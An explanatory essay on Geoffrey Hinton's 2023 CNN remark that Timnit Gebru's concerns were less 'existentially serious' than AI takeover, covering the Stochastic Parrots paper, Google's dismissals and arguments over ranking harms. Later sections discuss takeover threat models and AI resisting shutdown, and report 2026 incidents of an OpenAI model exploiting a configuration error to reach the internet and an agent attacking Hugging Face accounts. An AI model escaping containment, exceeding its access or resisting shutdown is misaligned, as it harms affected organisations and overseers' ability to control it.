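# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 remark about Timnit Gebru's concerns and the reply from AI ethics researchers

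## What Hinton said on CNN, and what had happened at Google before

On 2 May 2023, CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* aired an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern artificial intelligence possible. He had just left Google to warn about the technology's dangers. Tapper asked whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whose job at Google had ended in a public dispute in December 2020. Hinton answered that their concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Within days, several researchers who had also clashed with Google objected.

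The exchange involved two fields that outsiders often confuse. AI ethics is research and advocacy on bias, surveillance, labour conditions, accountability and other harms of AI systems in use. AI safety is research and advocacy on keeping increasingly capable AI systems under human control and preventing catastrophe. Gebru had become known for her work in AI ethics. Hinton had spent his career building AI and, by his own account, had only recently and suddenly begun to worry about the central concern of AI safety.

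### Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, studied electrical engineering at Stanford and took a doctorate in computer vision. She and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested facial-recognition software and found that it misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for white men, as Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounted. Gebru also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field. At Google, she and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team and built it up to about a dozen people.

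Her time there ended over a paper about large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT did not yet exist, but the models were growing fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text. In the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model would be too big.

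"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the environment. It cited an earlier study's estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. That case used unusually large amounts of energy. Training a basic version of BERT once, without such a search, took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper mainly argued that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan bear the effects of a warming climate, while nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

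The argument about bias starts with the sources of the training text. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training data by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up at most 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors. Cleaning the data could make the bias worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, including pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues argued that a model trained on the remaining text reproduces the prejudices in it and can amplify them, and that the model's output may end up in the training data of the next model.

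This was hard to check for because the datasets had grown too large to document after the fact. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called the problem "documentation debt" and proposed that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its section on meaning. It argued that a language model is trained only on the form of language and strings words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people cannot help treating fluent language as the work of someone who means it. That makes machine-written text easy to trust and abuse. Extremists, for example, could fill a message board with invented sympathisers to draw in recruits. The paper also cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested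 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made fairly modest recommendations. It said researchers should weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, select and document training data carefully, consider beforehand how a project might fail, and look for research directions that do not depend on ever larger models.

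### Two departures from Google

Google's research managers decided in November 2020 that the paper should not appear under the company's name. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract it by 27 November. Gebru asked who had objected, and to what. In an email to colleagues, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that her manager could only read criticisms to her from a confidential document, and that she was not allowed to know who had written it. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that December that Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the names.

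Gebru then said she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and exactly what they had said, and if it made its review process more open. According to Rolling Stone India, she wrote that she would otherwise consider resigning, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff she had said she would leave and "work on an end date". She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and telling her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they made no difference. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, she announced that Google had dismissed her.

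Dean's email to staff, which Platformer also printed, gave the company's version: "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru has always said that Google fired her. The two sides agree on much of what happened. She had raised the possibility of leaving and, by her own account, wanted to discuss a last day after her holiday. Google ended her employment at once. Fortune reported two days later that, according to Gebru, her managers gave the email to the mailing list as the reason. Because Google chose the day and supplied the grounds, its action was closer to firing her than to accepting a resignation, although her ultimatum gave Google the opportunity.

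Dean also defended the decision on the paper. He wrote that its authors had given Google one day to review it instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* cast some doubt on the second complaint. The draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though its authors judged that work insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal.

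The paper came out in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender presented the work that September in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), and her slides listed Margaret Mitchell and three other co-authors.

By then Mitchell had lost her job too. Google fired her on 19 February 2021, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. The company said that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its network. Mitchell had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and Google had locked her out of its systems five weeks before firing her. On the day of the firing, the company's head of research conceded that Google should have handled Gebru's case with more sensitivity. Gebru later founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence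 Research Institute (DAIR) to work on AI outside the industry (Fortune, 2022).

### Hinton's resignation and his warnings

Hinton was at Google throughout these events. In 2012, he and two graduate students at the University of Toronto built a program that could identify objects in pictures. It was a neural network, which learns from examples through many simple connected units. Google paid $44 million for the company he had started around the technology, according to Fortune (2024), and he worked at Google part-time for the next ten years. In 2018 he won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

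On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google "has acted very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported. He also told the BBC that he was 75 and it was time to retire.

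Hinton warned that week of some near-term harms. AI could take away jobs, and it could flood the internet with false photos, videos and text until people would "not be able to know what is true anymore", as SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him. He worried more about machines becoming smarter than people. In BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said he thought digital systems might overtake human minds because many copies of the same model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. He also described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, and the robots set one of getting more power.

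Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether they would become more intelligent than people. He still did not want to stop work on AI. He expected it to bring far more benefit than risk in the short term, and he thought a pause in America would only give China the lead.

### The exchange on CNN

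Tapper first asked how AI could kill people. Hinton replied that a system much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it from them. It could also write programs, he said, so it would find ways around any restrictions. Asked what to do about it, he said he had no solution and wanted people to think hard about the problem.

Tapper then said that some whistleblowers had been warning about AI for years, and that Google had forced out one of them, Timnit Gebru, for voicing "his" concerns. He asked whether Hinton, "looking back on it", wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton first pointed out that Gebru is a woman. Tapper apologised, and Hinton answered the question in three sentences.

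Hinton began, "So, they were rather different concerns from mine." On the subject of AI takeover, this is accurate. "Stochastic Parrots" lists in its conclusion environmental and financial costs, wasted research effort, stereotyping, denigration, the spread of extremist ideology and wrongful arrest. It does not list losing control of machines more intelligent than people, which would have been an odd inclusion because the paper denies that language models understand anything. But the concerns partly overlapped. Hinton had spent the previous day warning about large amounts of false text, and Bender and colleagues had warned two years earlier about machines that produce plausible text on demand for people who do not care whether it is true.

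He then said, "I think it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first." Hinton had done this himself, while Gebru had raised her concerns from inside the company and lost her job. He did not say whether he meant the remark as an explanation of his earlier silence, as advice, or as an observation about working for a large firm.

Hinton then made the remark that caused the trouble, saying that "their concerns aren't as existentially serious as the idea of these things" becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He did not define "existentially", but about a minute later he spoke of "the existential threat of A.I. taking over" and compared it to a nuclear war, which everybody would lose. That is close to what AI safety researchers mean by existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. On this reading, he was ranking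 dangers by how much of humanity they threaten. He did not call the whistleblowers' concerns false or unimportant.

Tapper had asked about support for colleagues, and Hinton replied by comparing dangers and commenting on timing, without saying yes or no. Tapper did not press him and moved on to a clip of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Moments later, Hinton said he was "just a scientist" who had suddenly realised that these systems were getting smarter than people, and he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle".

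### How others retold the remark

Later accounts changed the wording of Hinton's remark in small but important ways. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, published the same week, the interviewer told Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, that Hinton had downplayed Gebru's concerns by saying her ideas were less "existentially serious" than his own. Hinton had compared the concerns of a group of whistleblowers with the prospect of takeover. The interviewer's version compares Gebru's ideas with Hinton's, which makes the remark sound like one scientist's verdict on another's intellect. Rolling Stone India, in August, kept the comparison with takeover but also referred to "Gebru's ideas". Hinton restated his view more carefully to the magazine for the same article.

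Hinton's words were "their concerns". "Their" could refer to Gebru alone, but Tapper had begun with "some whistleblowers" and Hinton had just pointed out that Gebru was a woman, so he most likely meant the group. CNN issued the text as a rush transcript, and it contains slips. For example, it has Hinton citing "a few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, while the network's written story has "very few examples", which his argument requires. A slip of that kind would not turn "concerns" into "ideas".

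The paraphrases still had some basis, because Hinton's answer did rank Gebru's concerns below his own, whichever noun one uses. She was the only whistleblower Tapper had named, so anyone watching would have taken the answer to cover her.

CNN's own article about the interview mentioned none of this. In *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, Jennifer Korn reported Hinton's fears about manipulation, his doubts about a pause and his admission that he had no solution. The headline used his phrase about blowing the whistle, but the article left out the question about earlier whistleblowers.

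## Whether present harms are less serious than an AI takeover

Hinton ranked the dangers in one sentence on CNN and did not argue for the ranking there, but he gave most of an argument in other 2023 interviews. The argument is that a takeover would affect everyone and is likely enough to matter, and that the seriousness of a danger depends on how much harm it would do, how many people it would harm, and how likely it is. If these claims are all true, a takeover is a more serious danger than bias and discrimination.

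Hinton stood by his remark when Rolling Stone asked him about it that summer. He said the possibility that digital intelligence would replace people as the "apex intelligence" was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". This time he left out the word "existentially" and specified that the threat was to humanity. He also brought in urgency, which is different from seriousness. A surgeon, for example, will stop a bleed before treating a cancer that is more likely to kill the patient. The magazine's writer, in the version that Rolling Stone India printed, took Hinton to be more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality", which overlooks his call to confront bias and discrimination urgently.

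### The case for the ranking

A week after the CNN interview, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), Hinton explained why he thought an AI takeover threatened everyone. The Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans were "all in the same boat", he said, because none of them would want a superintelligence to take control. He called the other threats "also severe", and mentioned job losses that would make the rich richer and fakes that would make it impossible to know what is true. But some people stand to gain from these other threats, and Hinton said some politicians would like to see democracy lost.

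The AI takeover Hinton described fits the usual definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent loss of humanity's future as well as extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. An earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Either definition could include a takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless, but would exclude a war that killed a hundred million people if humanity recovered from it.

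The claim about likelihood is much easier to dispute, because Hinton's evidence was mostly about intelligence. A Google chatbot had explained to him why jokes were funny. He also told PBS that systems like ChatGPT knew thousands of times more than any one person, even though they had about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that they probably had a better way of learning. This is a reason to expect machines smarter than people, but a further argument is needed to show that such machines would seize power.

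AI safety researchers usually rely here on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources will help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people, without malice, so that they cannot turn it off, then uses their bodies as material. Hinton's worry about robots that give themselves the sub-goal of getting more power has the same structure.

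In the PBS interview, Hinton did not put a number on the risk. "We just don't know", he said, and compared predicting the future to looking into fog that becomes a wall at about five years. Experts who have given numbers disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent and another, Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In a large survey by AI Impacts, roughly 40 per cent of the machine-learning researchers who answered put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10 per cent.

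Field's own survey covered 111 experts. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and they may not be typical. Surveys like these can't establish the probability of a takeover, since no respondent has seen one, but the results make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern.

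The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rule helps Hinton's case. Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Price compares the seven people who died with the eight billion whom an AI catastrophe could kill.

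He also compares the risk with that of air travel, where he estimates about one serious accident in every ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the species. It is crude because nobody has said what would count as one flight. Still, many researchers gave estimates above one in ten, which is more than a million times higher, so the bound could be far off and their estimates would still exceed it.

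According to a well-known objection called Pascal's mugging, if even tiny probabilities matter when the possible disaster is big enough, anyone could block anything by imagining a sufficiently large one. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities of AI catastrophe that experts have suggested are "very far from tiny". His case therefore depends on expert opinion, which is divided, but he thinks the division itself favours caution, because dismissing a real catastrophe would do far more harm than preparing for one that never happens. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks for the same reason.

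The usual way to compare harms is to multiply the probability of each by its size, which strongly favours Hinton's view. As a made-up example, suppose that a present harm is certain and that someone judges its total effect on people to be as bad as one million deaths. A takeover that killed all eight billion people would match it at a probability of 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. At a probability of 10 per cent, the takeover would count as 800 million deaths, 800 times as much as the present harm.

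The break-even point depends on the assumptions. It would rise to 0.25 per cent if the present harm did the same damage every year for twenty years. Counting all the people who would never be born after an extinction would lower it considerably. But someone who accepts the method and thinks the chance of a deadly takeover is even 1 per cent will find it hard to avoid Hinton's conclusion.

### What the sum leaves out

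The method measures harm in equivalent deaths, so the total is the same whether the harm falls on AI companies' shareholders or on other people. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect in a robbery and carjacking. They held her for 11 hours. Rolling Stone India also described content moderators in Kenya who watched videos of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT, some of them for as little as $1.32 an hour. People like these had little say in how companies built or used the systems, and the benefits went mostly to others.

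People who have already been wronged also have a claim on whoever wronged them. Woodruff, for example, sued over her arrest. A court hearing her case would not consider how likely an AI takeover was, and a police force could hardly cite that risk as a reason not to compensate her. Defenders of Hinton's ranking can correctly answer that eight billion people have a claim not to die, but their claim to protection from a possible harm does not remove the obligation to compensate people for harm already done.

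The best use of money also depends on how much it can reduce each danger. In the invented example, a 1 per cent chance of takeover would count as 80 million deaths, against one million for the present harm. Suppose that a sum of money could either end a tenth of the present harm or lower the chance of takeover from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. The first use would save the equivalent of 100,000 lives and the second 80,000, so the money would do more good against the present harm, even though takeover is 80 times graver. If the money could lower the chance of takeover by ten times as much, it would do more good against takeover.

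Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. For some present harms, people know what a remedy looks like. Rolling Stone India described an older Black woman in Los Angeles, identified by the pseudonym Mellow, whom a scoring system had rated ineligible for housing. She appealed several times without success, until she cornered a city official at a public event and the official approved a review. Letting a person reconsider a bad score requires no scientific breakthrough. Hinton, by contrast, told PBS that there might be no way to control superintelligent machines. He wanted to find out, and thought that spending on safety and control should rise from about 1 per cent of the money going into AI to about half.

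In one respect, though, Hinton thought takeover would be easier to deal with. Because it threatened every country, he expected governments and companies to cooperate against it, as rivals did to avoid nuclear war. The record so far is mixed. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump had agreed with President Xi that September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump later told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

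One danger can be more serious than another without having priority for money or effort. Hinton's restatement is consistent with this, since he called an AI takeover the more serious threat but also called discrimination urgent.

### Two senses of "existential"

Hinton's critics objected to his use of the word "existential" as well as to his ranking of the harms. Meredith Whittaker told Fast Company that she found it "stunning" to say that present harms were not existential, when Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs felt them most. She heard the remark as "Those aren't existential to me". She argued that Hinton was rich and had invested in AI start-ups, so present harms did not affect him, while a superintelligent machine would threaten the position of men like him at the top.

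Gebru and others made a similar argument on 8 May in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They denied that "only wealthy white men" should decide which threats to society count as existential. They wrote that the risks were existential for people such as refugees who were losing the right to asylum because of racism in border management, and those whom biased systems were cutting off from vital financial services.

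The critics used "existential" in a different sense from Hinton's. He was talking about humanity's survival, or at least its control over its own future, while they were talking about whether particular people and groups can go on living, or live as equals. A refugee whom a government wrongly sends back to a war zone, for example, may die there even if humanity survives. Hinton and the critics could agree that she faces an existential threat in the critics' sense, and that a danger to eight billion people is greater than a danger to her.

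But their objection does answer part of what he said. On CNN he used "existentially" without defining it, while talking about people who had warned of wrongful arrests and exploited workers. A listener could easily conclude that those were mere inconveniences. The examples in the letter correct that impression. They also show that "all in the same boat" describes present harms very badly, even though it fits a takeover fairly well. If the people who set priorities are mostly safe from present harms, they are likely to underestimate them, and the million deaths in the invented example could be the wrong figure.

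Whittaker's point about Hinton's wealth is weaker as an argument against the ranking. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's AI ethics team, made the point more broadly when she told Rolling Stone that people who worry about AI doom tend to be rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they look for the world's biggest problems elsewhere. That may well explain why some people notice one danger before another, but it doesn't change how likely machines are to escape human control, and a takeover would harm the refugee too.

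### Consciousness and the off switch

Whittaker also doubted that the danger of a takeover was real, describing it as "largely kind of made up". She told Fast Company that she saw no evidence that large machine-learning models had "the spark of consciousness". She said people fall into a kind of trance when a machine seems to listen and respond to them, much as children frighten themselves with ghost stories.

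She was probably right about the trance. Bender and colleagues had made a similar point about readers who supply the meaning in a machine's fluent text. But Hinton's argument does not depend on machines being conscious. He told PBS that bringing sentience into the discussion "just clouds the issue". To take over, a system would need to be able to plan, persuade people and break into computers, whether or not it felt anything. Hinton does believe that chatbots really think and understand, and many people disagree with him, but he could give up that belief and still give the same warning.

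Her other objection was that "we can still unplug the servers." AI runs in data centres that need electricity and cooling water, and she added that a warming climate might flood the centres or dry up the water anyway. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of the experts agreed that people could always turn off AI systems that behaved badly. AI safety researchers overwhelmingly disagreed. They point out that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and Hinton had argued on CNN that it could persuade people not to turn it off.

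An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 partly tested the objection. One of the company's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it improved its safeguards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). People did stop the model, which supports Whittaker. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone ended it by hand, as Rob Thubron reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

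The model had been trying to answer a research question and, as far as the report shows, did not resist being turned off. The episode therefore shows that a company can halt a system that gets around its restrictions, but not what would happen with a more capable one that tried to stay on. Whittaker's remark that "we" can unplug the servers also fits awkwardly with her warning, in the same interview, that a handful of corporations control this technology and decide what it does. If they do, the decision to unplug the servers belongs to those corporations, which make money by keeping them running.

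### Whether present harms can add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is a mistake to treat takeover and present harms as separate things to weigh against each other, as both sides have done so far. She cites Hinton's CNN remark as a notable example of this mistake. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, as in the paperclip story. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms pile up and weaken the institutions people rely on, until a shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

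She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, when fakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Cheap connected devices have given criminals a way into homes and power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people no longer trust what they hear. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation already spreading before the blackouts deepens divisions and makes it harder to restore order. Governments that might once have worked together are too busy with their own crises, and regional conflicts grow into wars. All this happens without any single machine taking over, as each problem makes the next one harder to contain.

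A recent event gives some support to the idea that the two kinds of danger overlap. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and compromised accounts across four services, which led to a Senate investigation. Condon called it a "now notorious incident" that raised fears that the industry was losing control. The attack was a present harm, because other organisations had to deal with the damage. It was also a small example of what Hinton had warned about, an AI system acting beyond what its makers wanted.

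Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can spread around the world quickly, but the world recovered from it, and an existential catastrophe is by definition one from which there is no recovery. Her story shows how such a collapse could happen, but not that it is likely. The same is true of the story of the paperclip machine, and she sees no inherent reason to think hers less plausible.

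The argument also supports concern about some present harms more than others. It is fairly easy to see how disinformation, surveillance or insecure software could weaken a whole society, but harder to see how Woodruff's arrest could lead to the fall of civilisation. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications. Defending Gebru's concerns on these grounds alone would therefore leave out many of the people she was concerned about, even though Woodruff's arrest was wrong whether or not it made collapse more likely.

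## Whether Hinton owed earlier critics support, and who gets believed

Hinton could be right that an AI takeover is the graver danger and still have let down colleagues who raised other dangers before him. Much of the anger at him in May 2023 was about how he had treated those colleagues. His critics asked why he had kept quiet while Google pushed them out. They also thought he was getting credit for warnings that women had given years earlier, and that people believed him because of who he was.

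### His silence at Google

Whittaker had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine-vision software for American military drones. When Fast Company asked whether Hinton had supported her at the time, she said she had not known him well, though they had sometimes been in the same room. She said she had not seen him at any of the rallies, or seen him come out in support when Google hired what she called a union-busting firm. She called his round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers.

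Mitchell was also upset with Hinton for not speaking out during a decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

Whittaker argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that someone who says nothing while a company retaliates against a colleague is therefore "tacitly endorsing" an environment that punishes people for speaking. She counted her own 2019 departure as a case of retaliation. She says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to leave. Olson wrote in *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner* that Whittaker resigned with a public warning about the company's direction, which is compatible with her being pressured to resign.

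Taken literally, the claim about endorsement goes too far. Most of Google's employees said nothing in public about Gebru, and many of them were probably afraid or unsure what had happened. But Whittaker's argument still holds without the word "endorsing". Whatever senior people privately think, when they keep quiet, managers learn that they can punish a critic with few consequences, and junior staff see what might happen to them.

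That applies to Hinton more than to most people. Whittaker told Olson that it was "really, really scary to go up against Google", and she had to spend thousands of dollars on lawyers after helping to organise a staff walkout in 2018. According to Rolling Stone India, Gebru spent months dealing with the press, hiring lawyers and fending off stalkers, and she lost weight from the stress. Hinton was in his seventies and had already won the highest honour in his field. Saying a few sentences would have harmed him much less than speaking out harmed them, and Google would have found him harder to ignore.

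### Hinton's explanations

Hinton gave his fullest explanation to Rolling Stone that summer. He said he had not interacted with Gebru while he was at Google, and had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views about it. This is a better answer than the one he gave on CNN, because it at least addresses why he did not support her. The facts were in dispute, and someone who hears incompatible accounts from people he trusts has a good reason not to say publicly who is right.

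It is a weaker reason for doing nothing at all. Safiya Noble, a scholar who had written a book on racism in search engines, had never met Gebru either, but when she saw Gebru's tweet about losing her job, she sent her a private message asking, "Are you OK?" Hinton could also have defended fair treatment without taking Gebru's side. He could have objected to Google's refusal to tell her who had criticised her paper, even if he thought her ultimatum was a mistake.

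Jeff Dean had apologised in 2021 for how Google managed Gebru's exit, and the company had changed how it handled research disputes and departures, as Rolling Stone India reported. So when Tapper asked about the whistleblowers in 2023, Hinton could have conceded as much as Google already had.

Gebru recalled seeing four or five Black people at academic conferences of five, six or seven thousand. In a field like that, a prominent scientist who relies on colleagues he knows well to understand a dispute over race is likely to hear from very few people in Gebru's position. Hinton said he had no contact with her at Google, so he did not hear her side directly.

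Hinton had said on CNN that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his. This may explain why he paid them little attention, but people can defend a colleague's right to publish research without sharing her worries. The dangers of AI were also not entirely new to him in 2023. Olson recalls a 2015 *New Yorker* article in which Hinton talked with another researcher about how politicians could use AI to terrorise people. When asked why he still did the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

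But his fear of a takeover was recent. Thalen, in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. It would be unfair to blame him for not warning in 2020 about a danger he did not yet think was close. He could still have spoken about the misuse of AI, which he had been discussing since at least 2015.

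### Whether leaving first works better

Hinton's other reason was that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker agreed, if "personal ease is your metric", but did not think it was more effective. She had turned to labour organising because employees who act together can refuse to do work that the company can't do without them.

Whittaker's own campaign is good evidence for this, since Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested. But in April 2026 Google signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose, even though more than 600 employees had signed a letter asking its chief executive to refuse classified work. A research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, resigned over the deal after spending months trying to persuade senior colleagues to stop it. Signing a letter is much weaker than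 refusing to work, so this doesn't refute Whittaker, but it does show how hard it can be to get from signing a letter to refusing to work.

Leaving got Hinton an unusually large audience. Journalists all over the world covered his resignation, and politicians and technology executives asked to meet him. His decision may also have encouraged others. Catherine Olsson, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that she often thought about when she would quit and could already tell his move would influence her. But few people can expect front-page coverage when they resign, and many cannot afford to leave their jobs. Olson pointed out that the researchers who spoke before Hinton "didn't have retirement to fall back on".

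Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about AI without considering the effect on the company, which also supports his critics. If one of the most famous scientists at Google felt he could not do so while he worked there, a junior researcher had much more reason to keep quiet. This makes Hinton's silence easier to understand, but it also means he had some idea of the pressure people like Gebru faced.

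### Who warned first

Whittaker wrote on Twitter that Hinton's alarm was "not new or novel", and that women including Gebru, Mitchell and herself had raised it years before and suffered retaliation for it. Thalen quoted her and another user, who thought Hinton's concerns were "the very same" as those of Gebru and her team. Olson wrote that other researchers had been "ringing the same alarm bells".

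Earlier critics deserve the credit for raising some of Hinton's concerns before he did. Gebru and her co-authors had already warned about convincing false text and people who would misuse it. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as saying that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. He also worried about jobs, and other researchers had long warned that automation would wipe out the jobs of some marginalised communities.

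The people who had warned before Hinton about his main concern, machines escaping human control, were mostly AI safety researchers and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. If he owed anyone credit for that warning, he owed it to them. Hinton acknowledged that "a few people" had believed machines could become smarter than humans when he still thought this was far off.

News coverage made the two sets of warnings easier to confuse. Allyn (2023), reporting for NPR, played a clip of Hinton saying that machines smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". Allyn then said that Hinton meant something "more like" disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. Disinformation was one of Hinton's worries, but it was not the one he described in the clip. A listener who knew his views only from Allyn's explanation could reasonably have thought that Gebru had already raised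 all of his concerns.

Some of the critics also called the danger of a takeover science fiction, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Hinton was repeating them. Gebru had never warned of a takeover, so Hinton did not take his main warning from her. Within days, Whittaker said on Twitter that the alarm was old and that she was not disputing that AI posed risks, and in Fast Company she called a superintelligent machine a "sci-fi fantasy". These statements are consistent if the old alarm was about the harm companies do with AI and the fantasy was only about superintelligence. But then Hinton's most important claim was new, at least compared with hers, and she had to show that it was wrong, not just that she had spoken first about other things.

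Not all the other critics had this difficulty. In the remarks O'Brien quoted, Mitchell said that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She treated his concern as different from hers and less pressing, but she did not call it imaginary or accuse him of repeating anyone. Olson, by contrast, wrote that his concerns "certainly make sense" and should have come sooner. Gebru and the other signers of the open letter of 8 May said they discussed "real and present danger and not science fiction", but they did not claim that Hinton's warning was the same as theirs.

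### Who gets believed

The open letter was mostly about whom journalists and politicians listen to. Gebru and 15 others published it six days after the CNN interview. They described themselves as women and non-binary people of the "global majority", meaning people who are not white, who make up most of the world's population. The signers included a digital-rights activist from Myanmar, the founder of Azerbaijan Internet Watch, the head of Whistleblower Aid, and Noble. Some signers had gone into exile after speaking out against oppressive governments.

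In the text Free Press published, they wrote that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined media coverage of the risks for far too long. They asked journalists to consult a wider range of experts, and policymakers to seek guidance from the communities that technology harmed most. As part of this appeal, they objected to letting "only wealthy white men" define existential threats, and added that the "closed networks these men represent" could neither fully define the problem nor supply all the solutions.

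Hinton had told CNN that technology companies had the best chance of working out how to control AI, though he had not said that only people like him should decide. His claim is plausible for a superintelligent machine, because the companies know most about how the systems work. It is much less plausible for a biased system for approving loans, because rejected applicants may notice a problem before its makers do.

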